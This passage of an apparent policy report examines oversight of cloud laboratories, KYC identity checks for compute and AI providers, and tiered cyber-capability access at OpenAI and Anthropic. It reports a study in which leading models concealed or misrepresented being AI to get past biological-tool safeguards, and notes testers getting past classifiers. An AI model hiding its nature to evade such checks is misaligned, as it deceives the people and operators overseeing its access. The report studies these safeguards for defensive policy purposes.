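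A contract research firm also runs experiments for clients, but its scientists usually discuss the client's aim, help design the study and interpret the results. A cloud laboratory's staff may do none of this. Under the *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023), Emerald Cloud Lab gives no scientific advice, and customers are solely responsible for describing their experiments properly. An operator can therefore have a record of every liquid transfer without knowing what the project is for.

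Customers still need some laboratory skill. Brockmann and colleagues point out that customers have to set sensible objectives and foresee where an experiment might fail, and that nobody can watch it in person for them. Some techniques have no robotic version. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that cloud laboratories are poorly suited to custom-built apparatus and to work that an expert has to improvise by hand. A cloud laboratory could at most help someone develop and test a weapon. Producing it at scale and delivering it would remain major obstacles, and Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud laboratory for military-scale production without detection.

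### Where the operator can step in

An operator can intervene when it admits a customer, reviews a protocol, supplies or accepts materials, runs the experiment and ships the products. Emerald's terms give it strong powers at most of these points. Emerald can inspect any experiment or sample, refuse a job for any reason, suspend an account, destroy dangerous material and ban a customer permanently. However, the terms do not commit Emerald to using these powers on every order.

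Operators told Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here*, that they reviewed all planned experiments and had systems to flag or reject any that looked illegal or dangerous. The think tank CNAS (2024) found that most cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious activity but some did not. Neither account shows how well the checks work. At Emerald, software checks commands against a set of authorised experiments, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for AI-run laboratories. This can block commands the laboratory does not allow, but a permitted experiment can still serve a harmful purpose.

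The law mostly covers materials. US regulations restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and many countries require a licence to export a listed pathogen. Rules on data and software are much less clear. Brockmann and colleagues report that countries disagree about whether giving a foreign customer online access to controlled software counts as an export, and early research results often fall under an exemption for basic science.

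| Point of control | What operators say or reserve the right to do | Legal duties | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting the customer | Emerald requires a valid e-mail address and payment in advance; other operators commonly ask for an affiliation | Sanctions and export rules exclude some customers | How many operators verify what customers tell them |
| Reviewing the protocol | Operators say they review planned experiments | Export rules may cover some technical data | Who reviews, what they look for and how often they refuse |
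| Controlling materials | Emerald accepts only materials suitable for the second of four biosafety levels, and certifies new hazardous substances first | Permits for restricted pathogens and drugs; export licences | How often operators test whether a sample matches its description |
| Watching the run | Emerald can inspect experiments and suspend access | Few specific to cloud laboratories | Whether anyone looks for misuse as well as faults |
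| Shipping products | Emerald can destroy or return dangerous material | Export licences and rules on hazardous shipments | How often operators test what they send out |

Emerald's terms date from October 2023, and its sales staff may ask new customers for more than the terms require.

Y. J. Lee and Del Castello of RAND called in November 2024 for standard biosecurity measures across cloud laboratories, and a RAND paper of April 2025 examined how such laboratories could help people with harmful aims. Two years after the 2024 call, the industry still appears to have no shared protocol like the one that gene synthesis companies adopted in 2009. There is general guidance, such as GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, which identifies ten components of good practice for laboratories that handle biological agents. But guidance for ordinary laboratories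 is written for institutions that know their own scientists, and a cloud laboratory's operator may not know its users.

Technical proposals are also at an early stage. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (October 2026) leaves automatic biosecurity review for future work. The planned software would detect any protocol that would make new DNA or RNA and send the sequence for screening. The new university network might be the quickest place to try this, because the government could make screening a condition of its grants, as it has for buyers of synthetic DNA.

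### GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo

Operators also have to deal with AI models that design the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (5 February 2026) announced that GPT-5 had spent six months directing work at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. The method combines DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria and many other chemicals, and small changes to the recipe can greatly affect the yield. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from its brightness.

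GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. Robots prepared and measured them, and software sent the results back to GPT-5, which designed the next batch. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds. The better-known figure of 36,000 is the total for the whole project.

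The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published record of $698. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the protein it yields:

previous record: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 g = $698 per gram

GPT-5's best: about $1,283 ÷ 3.04 g = $422 per gram

So the saving came partly from a cheaper recipe and partly from a 27% higher yield.

People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and reformulated solutions that the machines had dispensed unevenly. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed and retested leading mixtures by hand in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from tests in tubes, where yields are usually higher than on the robots' plates.

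The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. But staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The project is good evidence that a model can run a long search within a process that experts have built, but much weaker evidence that a model could set up the process itself, or do equally well on a problem without such a quick and clear measure of success. OpenAI also acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system.

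Even so, the instruments sent their measurements straight to GPT-5, which removed a difficulty that probably held back the novices in Active Site's trial.

Before the robots ran each design, software checked whether the laboratory could carry it out, but not whether it was dangerous. Two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious flaws, which staff found only afterwards. On one of them, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients. The team then tightened the check, but an automatic check catches only the problems its programmers thought to test for.

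The same software also limited GPT-5 to a list of approved ingredients and permitted volumes, which could make safety review much faster. A reviewer would need 600 hours to examine all 36,000 mixtures at a minute each. The reviewer could instead examine the list once and, if nothing on it could combine into something dangerous, let the model try any mixture it allows.

### When an agent is the customer

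Emerald's 2023 terms allow it to be used "only by a human being". Ginkgo, by contrast, has an AI agent called EstiMate in its public cloud laboratory, which opened in 2026 with more than 70 instruments. EstiMate reads a protocol in ordinary language and reports whether the machines can run it and at what price, according to Ginkgo Bioworks. ClaudSkills' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* gives customers' own agents instructions for choosing a protocol there, preparing the inputs and placing an order, so software could soon handle both sides of a purchase.

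Agents are already competent at some of this work. They matched or exceeded human experts overall on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests that includes writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may soon coordinate entire biological workflows, from planning to repeated improvement.

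A rule that admits only humans would be hard to enforce. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards meant to keep agents out of biological software were ineffective, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented the fact that they were AI. The study did not cover cloud laboratories, but an operator that relied on customers to disclose their use of agents would have the same problem.

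Who the agent is working for matters more. A user can mislead an agent about a project's purpose, and the agent can then repeat the false description in good faith. A university can pass every identity check while an agent on one of its accounts submits an experiment that nobody there has read. Emerald holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, with or without their knowledge. That rule settles who is liable afterwards, but it does not help the operator identify who is giving the instructions.

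One option is to require a verified person to approve the purpose, materials and general method, and let the agent vary the details within those limits. This is roughly how GPT-5 worked at Ginkgo, where staff had fixed the method and ingredients in advance. A person would have to approve any new material or method. This would slow honest customers somewhat, but far less than requiring approval for each plate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests adding an independent AI overseer to examine any sequence that an agent submits for synthesis, but argues that this kind of central screening is not enough on its own.

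### How much the operator's view is worth

Hosted equipment should be easier to govern than equipment in private hands. Nobody has to approve what the owner of an old benchtop synthesiser makes, but a cloud operator can refuse a job, stop it halfway or withhold the product. The operator also has a complete digital record that investigators can use.

But a detailed record may not show what a customer intends. Brockmann and colleagues found few warning signs that an operator could use beyond listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals, especially when the work involves something new. The record may not be enough for a conviction either, since many countries require proof that an exporter meant to break the rules.

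The benefit also depends on what customers would have done otherwise. Oversight increases when a company closes its own laboratory and moves the work to a cloud operator, but a group that had no laboratory also becomes more capable when it gains access to one. A small state weapons programme could gain a great deal. Brockmann and colleagues expect customer checks to hinder states less than individuals or terrorist groups, because a state can act through a genuine university or research institute.

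Operators could also lose their view of a project if the customer divides it among several of them. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, a prototype from a weekend-style programming event, starts from a similar problem within a single laboratory, where reviewers who look at individual steps can miss what the whole experiment does. Some invented numbers show how much this might matter. Suppose that an operator who sees an entire harmful project recognises it 80% of the time, and that each of three operators who see only a part has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them recognises it is:

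1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If each part looks almost entirely innocent and the chance per operator is only 1%, the combined chance falls to about 3%. Nobody has published real values for these chances, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Operators cannot simply treat divided work as suspicious, because honest scientists have good reasons for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* anticipates networks in which one laboratory prepares a sample, another analyses it and a third takes high-resolution images. Dividing a project also makes it harder for someone with a harmful aim. Materials may have to travel between sites, which creates more shipments that can be checked, and somebody still has to combine the results and work out why a step failed. Agents could help to combine results and diagnose failures, but they could not reduce the need for shipments.

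If operators pooled their records, they could see much of a project that a customer had divided among them, but customers would object to their competitors' suppliers seeing unpublished research. Emerald keeps customers' data private by default, though it can disclose the data when the authorities ask. Operators could instead share only the identities of customers whose orders they had refused, and give those customers a way to appeal. This would stop someone refused by one operator from quietly trying the next, provided that both had verified the customer's identity, but it would not reveal a divided project if every part had passed review.

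## Know-your-customer rules for AI

A list of refused customers does little good if people can return under another name. Banks have faced this problem for decades because money launderers need accounts but want to hide their identities. Most proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI borrow from government rules for banks.

### What a bank has to check

Suppose a man wants to open a bank account for a small import company. The bank checks his passport and the company's registration. If the registration names a second company as the owner, the bank has to keep tracing until it finds the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the import company. Under US rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it.

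The bank then judges how risky each customer is and examines the riskier ones more closely, for instance by asking where their money comes from. It must also keep monitoring customers' payments. If the import company starts to receive payments that do not fit its business, the bank must investigate and report anything suspicious to the US Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) treats all these duties as parts of KYC in finance. An AI company that asks a new user for a passport is carrying out only the first duty, which is to check the customer's identity.

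A passport and a matching selfie can establish who a customer is, but not why they want the service. A professional penetration tester and a burglar may both hold valid passports. To judge legitimacy, a provider needs evidence about the customer's job or project, and someone has to decide whether the customer's explanation makes sense.

A provider could in principle learn that a customer is over 18 without learning their name. A passport states nationality, but many access rules depend on other facts. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so it needs to know where a customer is and who owns the customer's employer.

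### Checks by the companies that rent out computers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules could apply to companies that rent out computing power or to companies that sell access to models. Egan and Heim proposed the first option. In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips from them, so a foreign military that could not buy the chips could still use them over the internet.

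The proposed checks would begin only when a customer's total computing approached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they could apply the threshold without reading anyone's code or data. They would record the customer's registration details, directors and beneficial owners, check these against government registries, and ask what the computing was for. They would report high-risk customers, such as those with no clear source of funding, to the government. They would also watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer who had claimed to be running a finished model.

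Egan and Heim argued that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would be more flexible than export controls on chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

The scheme would identify people who train very large models, but it would miss nearly everyone who misuses an existing one. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. An agent can do a day's software work for about $24, so the same money would buy roughly 2 million days of work, far more than anyone needs to break into a bank. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded running finished models from the proposal. They also accepted that some smaller models could be dangerous, but thought that monitoring all AI computing would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

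In January 2024, the US government proposed a broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Companies with good programmes against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

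The bureau's main worry was that attackers rent American servers, use them and quickly move to others, often through resellers that keep no record of their customers' identities. This part of the rule had no computing threshold, so it could have applied to a foreign criminal who rented one machine to run an open-weight model.

Businesses doubted that know-your-customer (KYC) rules would work. In an earlier consultation, respondents told the bureau that server companies usually asked new customers for an e-mail address and a payment method, and some argued that capable attackers could get around anything stricter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members would have borne much of the expense, called KYC costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 executive order behind the identity checks.

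The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted. The latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, is the close of the consultation on 29 April 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on AI training, but not the 2021 order.

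US policy has since concentrated on keeping computing power from China. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made KYC a condition of some licences to export advanced chips there. Under the rule, the Chinese buyer must screen its remote customers and keep out prohibited ones. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

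A third measure took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres will therefore have to trace who owns their customers, much as banks do. But because the rule depends on where a company is based, it applies to Chinese firms with harmless projects and not to American criminals.

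### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that sell models are closer to the people who might misuse them. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a "Verified Organization" check that developers might have to pass to use some of its future models. Singh (2025) reported that the check required a government-issued ID and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has since extended the scheme, and Anthropic has introduced its own. The table compares the two schemes as they stood in the second half of 2026, using OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

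| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to verify | People and organisations that want certain products, features, models or programmes | Users in "a few use cases" |
| What triggers a check | A request for one of these, or a notice from OpenAI | Use of certain capabilities, a routine integrity check, or another safety or legal measure |
| Documents for a person | Physical government photo ID, and a selfie if asked | Physical government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie |
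| Documents for a business | Legal name, address and official records, with a registration or tax number if asked | No separate business check described |
| If the check fails | The customer keeps their existing access | The user can try again, then ask Anthropic to look at the case |

Most people never face these checks. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that new ChatGPT users do not need a phone number, though developers need one to create their first API key.

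Anthropic says verification typically takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, verifying 1 billion users would take them about 83 million hours in total. Verifying only the 1% who wanted a sensitive capability would take about 830,000 hours. Both companies have chosen the narrower approach, which works only if they have correctly identified which capabilities require verification.

These checks mainly verify identity. OpenAI's business check can also include questions about what the organisation does and how it intends to use the service. Stricter vetting, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, is for people who want capabilities that other customers do not get.

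OpenAI keeps age checks separate from identity verification. Anthropic, by contrast, may ban an account after verification if the user is under 18 or signed up from an unsupported location, so a user who submits a passport to prove their name may lose the account because of their date of birth.

Identity checks also create a new store of sensitive documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds Anthropic users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view these records, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep copies or train its models on them.

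### Letting institutions vouch for scientists

A model company is badly placed to judge whether a stranger's biology project is legitimate. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving that job to universities, hospitals, companies and other research institutions, which already vet the scientists they employ. The proposal covers specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, but not general-purpose chatbots, which have far more users and many more innocent uses.

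The scheme has three tiers. In the first, a scientist applies through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust, and asks for more evidence of good oversight when the tool is more dangerous. It also refuses anyone on certain government lists, such as US sanctions lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

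In the second tier, software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. If it flags a design, a person reviews it, taking into account the scientist's stated purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could have a good reason to generate something similar to a viral protein. The same design from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, would lead to a closer investigation.

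The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flags or work that drifts from the stated purpose. Software can flag an account, but a person decides whether to suspend it. Only the first tier is KYC in the narrow sense. The other two are forms of monitoring, but they depend on the first because the reviewer needs a verified purpose to compare the designs with.

Hosts could adopt these measures through their terms of service, without waiting for a new law. Feldman and colleagues also want them to share lists of banned users, so that someone banned from one tool could not move to another. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its scientists.

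This threat gives institutions a reason to be careful, but it could also make them too cautious. Independent researchers could get access only if an institution sponsored them and took responsibility for their actions. A university would gain little and could lose a great deal by sponsoring a DIY biologist it barely knew. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, although it might only mean that the person had no contacts.

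One argument for the scheme is that it is hard to tell from a biological design whether it is dangerous. That is a good reason to check people as well as designs, but the second tier still relies on the same imperfect screening. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own scientists, and that the scheme does nothing about models people can download.

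### What a verified identity adds

KYC can deter people who fear being caught, make bans harder to escape, and give investigators a name to start from. A recent case at Anthropic shows how easily people can escape bans without it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, which the companies could use to train their own models. The companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

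Anthropic's account is useful evidence about identity because the same resellers could serve anyone, although this fraud concerned copying a product. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports export controls against China. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily send, so volume alone might not have exposed them.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. How much this helps depends on the price of a false or borrowed identity and how often a user needs a new one:

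cost of identities = (tasks attempted ÷ tasks completed before each ban) × price of an identity

Suppose that a verified identity costs $50 on the black market. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need $1 million to verify them all, and more each time Anthropic banned a batch. A thief who attempts 40 break-ins and loses an account after every four would need ten identities, for $500. Someone who needs help with a single biological project might need only one. Under these invented numbers, KYC is a serious obstacle to industrial-scale fraud, a small expense for the thief, and almost no obstacle to a patient attacker who avoids a ban.

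The formula also implies that KYC and monitoring strengthen each other. If the provider banned the thief after every break-in, the cost would rise to $2,000. If it never noticed the break-ins, the thief would need only one identity, however strict the check was.

A selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but someone can still verify an account with their own ID and then rent it out. OpenAI allows only one account or organisation per person, which limits how many accounts each helper can supply, but people willing to do this for money may still be easy to find. North Korean remote workers have fraudulently obtained jobs at technology companies by getting through hiring processes much more thorough than a five-minute identity check.

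A verified name can save investigators time, but they do not always need one. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. In South Korea, however, CrowdStrike found what were probably the attacker's own age and province but could not identify the person. A verified account might have given the police a name, though perhaps only that of someone who had rented the account out.

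### What banks have got for their money

Banks have followed such rules for much longer, and their experience is not very encouraging. The US reporting law took effect in the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce it for more than a decade, and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, reporting rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers avoided being reported by splitting their money into smaller amounts. Lawmakers later made this practice, known as structuring, a separate offence.

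Someone could stay under a computing threshold by dividing a large project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share information to catch this, but US competition law may limit what they can tell each other.

The rules are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. The figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than identity checks.

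Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, made the best-known case that this money is mostly wasted. *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that the rules affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recovered from criminals. If that ratio held for the 2022 estimate, the authorities would have recovered less than $2.7 billion.

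Recovered money is an incomplete measure, however. If a bank's checks deter a criminal from opening an account, they have worked even though the authorities recover nothing. Investigators may also use bank records to convict people of other crimes. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already questioned in 2018 whether anyone could evaluate the system properly without better data. These gaps weaken Pol's conclusion, but they don't show that the system works.

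Banking is a better guide to how KYC rules fail than to how much they would achieve in AI. A money launderer needs bank accounts for as long as the money keeps coming in, while someone misusing an agent may need it for only a few days, or may avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model. But AI companies could check far fewer people than banks do. Suppose that verifying 10 million users of sensitive capabilities cost $2 each, or $20 million a year, and that a successful attack did $10 million of damage. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented two attacks a year. Nobody knows whether they would prevent that many, but AI companies could help answer this by publishing how many people they refuse and how often banned customers return.

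### A verified employee who intends harm

The hardest case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks is someone whose record is clean until they act. Suppose a virologist has worked at a university for eight years, has no criminal record and belongs to a respected team that develops vaccines. She decides to make a weapon and applies for access to a protein design model.

Under the scheme in *Know Your Scientist*, she passes the first tier because she tells the truth about her identity and job. When the screening software flags a design that resembles a viral protein, the reviewer sees that it fits her vaccine work. The third tier might detect a quick move into an unrelated field, but she can spread the work over months and stay close to her usual research. Feldman and colleagues admit that such slow, careful misuse is hard to detect and that no access system fully solves the problem of insiders.

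Her good standing may even make reviewers less careful. When Edison and colleagues bought fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, the gene synthesis industry defended the suppliers partly by citing the customers' links to prominent laboratories.

The only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, may have been the work of a verified employee. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory and had authorised access to anthrax, was responsible. Ivins died before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax had come from.

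Stricter vetting would not help much, because such people are so rare. Righetti estimated that about 0.3 of every million capable people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt a biological attack in a given year. Among 100,000 verified biologists, that is:

100,000 × 0.3/1,000,000 = 0.03 attempts a year

This is about one attempt every 33 years. An annual interview that identified 90% of would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest scientists would be far better than any real interview is likely to be. It would still flag about 1,000 innocent people a year, or about 37,000 for every attacker it caught.

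KYC has some value even here. The virologist knows the provider can connect her name to everything she does with the model, which may deter her if she hopes to escape punishment but will not if she expects to die or wants the credit. Her university could also require a second scientist to approve any new line of work with the most dangerous tools. That would make it harder for her to act alone, provided the second scientist understood the work well enough to question it and did not depend on her for a job.

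## Capability gating: different abilities for different users

With capability gating, a provider can let verified customers do things that it blocks for everyone else. For example, it can help a penetration tester break into her client's network but refuse a thief who sends the same request.

### Five kinds of restriction

A company can withhold a model, release it first to selected defenders, block certain tasks, remove dangerous material from the training data, or limit how much each customer uses the model.

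| Restriction | Effect on a legitimate user | Effect on a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Loses every use of it, including harmless ones | Has to use a weaker or rival model |
| Releasing it to defenders first | Gets early access if selected, and perhaps safer software if not | Has to wait, and may find fewer flaws left |
| Blocking tasks with classifiers | Keeps most uses but meets some wrongful refusals | Gets no help with blocked tasks unless the classifier misses the request |
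| Removing dangerous training data | Gets worse results in related honest research | Gets less help, unless they can restore the missing knowledge |
| Limiting the volume of use | Has to spread large jobs over time or pay more | Can attack fewer targets, but may need only one |

OpenAI used several of these restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. It delayed the model after testing revealed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) then reported that the public would get Astra soon, but only a limited group of testers would get its full power.

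Withholding a model, or giving a few defenders early access to it, provides only temporary protection. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) predicted that many other companies would match Anthropic's best cyber model within 6 to 12 months and might release theirs without safeguards. The benefit of early access depends on how much defenders can repair before it ends.

Volume limits can even favour the attacker, because a defender has to check a whole program while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. If a program has 10 million lines of code and each customer may scan 1 million a month, the defender needs ten months, but the attacker can stop at the first serious flaw, which may turn up in the first month. Companies limit heavy use of their best models, but probably more to share out computing power than to prevent misuse. For example, subscribers to Anthropic's Max and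 Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models and then pay for more, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

A classifier is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden category. It supplements the main model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. No classifier can reliably tell from the text alone whether such a request is honest or malicious, so the company has to choose how many honest users to inconvenience.

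A trusted access programme lifts blocks on dual-use abilities for vetted users. Suppose a provider receives 1 million security requests a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. The classifier stops 950 malicious requests and 49,950 honest ones. If verified professionals send nine-tenths of the honest requests and the provider lifts the block for them, wrongful refusals fall to about 5,000 a day, and the classifier still blocks malicious users without approval at the same rate.

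Testers have found ways past the classifiers on leading models. In June Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have good enough safeguards to offer everyone abilities like those of Mythos Preview, its strongest cyber model at the time, and that it knew of no other developer that did. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its general models now block most cyber work, and the company is trying to reduce wrongful refusals of ordinary secure programming. OpenAI combines its safeguards with identity checks, account security and monitoring. It also gave government testers in the United States and Britain access to an earlier cyber model so they could examine its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

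### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. People on a paid plan can apply to the Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards block their work. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. The table gives the rules as of early December. A "red team" tests an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission.

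| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
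| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of professional standing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

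The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly registered flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. The month-old company in the gene synthesis example would fail because its registration is too recent. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

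Anthropic can check much of this evidence against public registers, but it relies more on the applicant's word about security. A firm seeking Red Team Access attests that it does background checks, controls its employees' devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some account settings, but a careless firm could still make a false declaration about its other security measures. A rejected applicant can also reapply after seven days, which gives an honest person time to supply a forgotten document but also lets a dishonest one make a false application more convincing.

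Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to do security work for clients needs a second approval. Usually, the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work.

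No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban stops only people who disclose their intent. Approval also does not change the safeguards on biology, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

### OpenAI's programme from February to December 2026

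OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals went through an automated identity check, while organisations that wanted fewer restrictions had to partner with the company, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also promised defenders $10 million in credits.

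In April, OpenAI added more access tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer refusals, for the highest one. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which at the time gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced, mostly offensive requests:

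| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because it removed only the outer safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol's training still made the model refuse. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI changed the training too. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it didn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. The results do indicate that Red approval, which gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, lets a user get about 63 times as many of these requests completed as an ordinary user of Sol.

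OpenAI has kept tighter control of its newer models. The next table lists the rules on OpenAI's help page in late November. "Reduced refusals" means the model will do more security work, though some safeguards remain.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
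| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same safeguards on either Astra model as any other customer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) had reported on 5 November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. The two accounts are compatible if "access" meant use of the model with the usual refusals.

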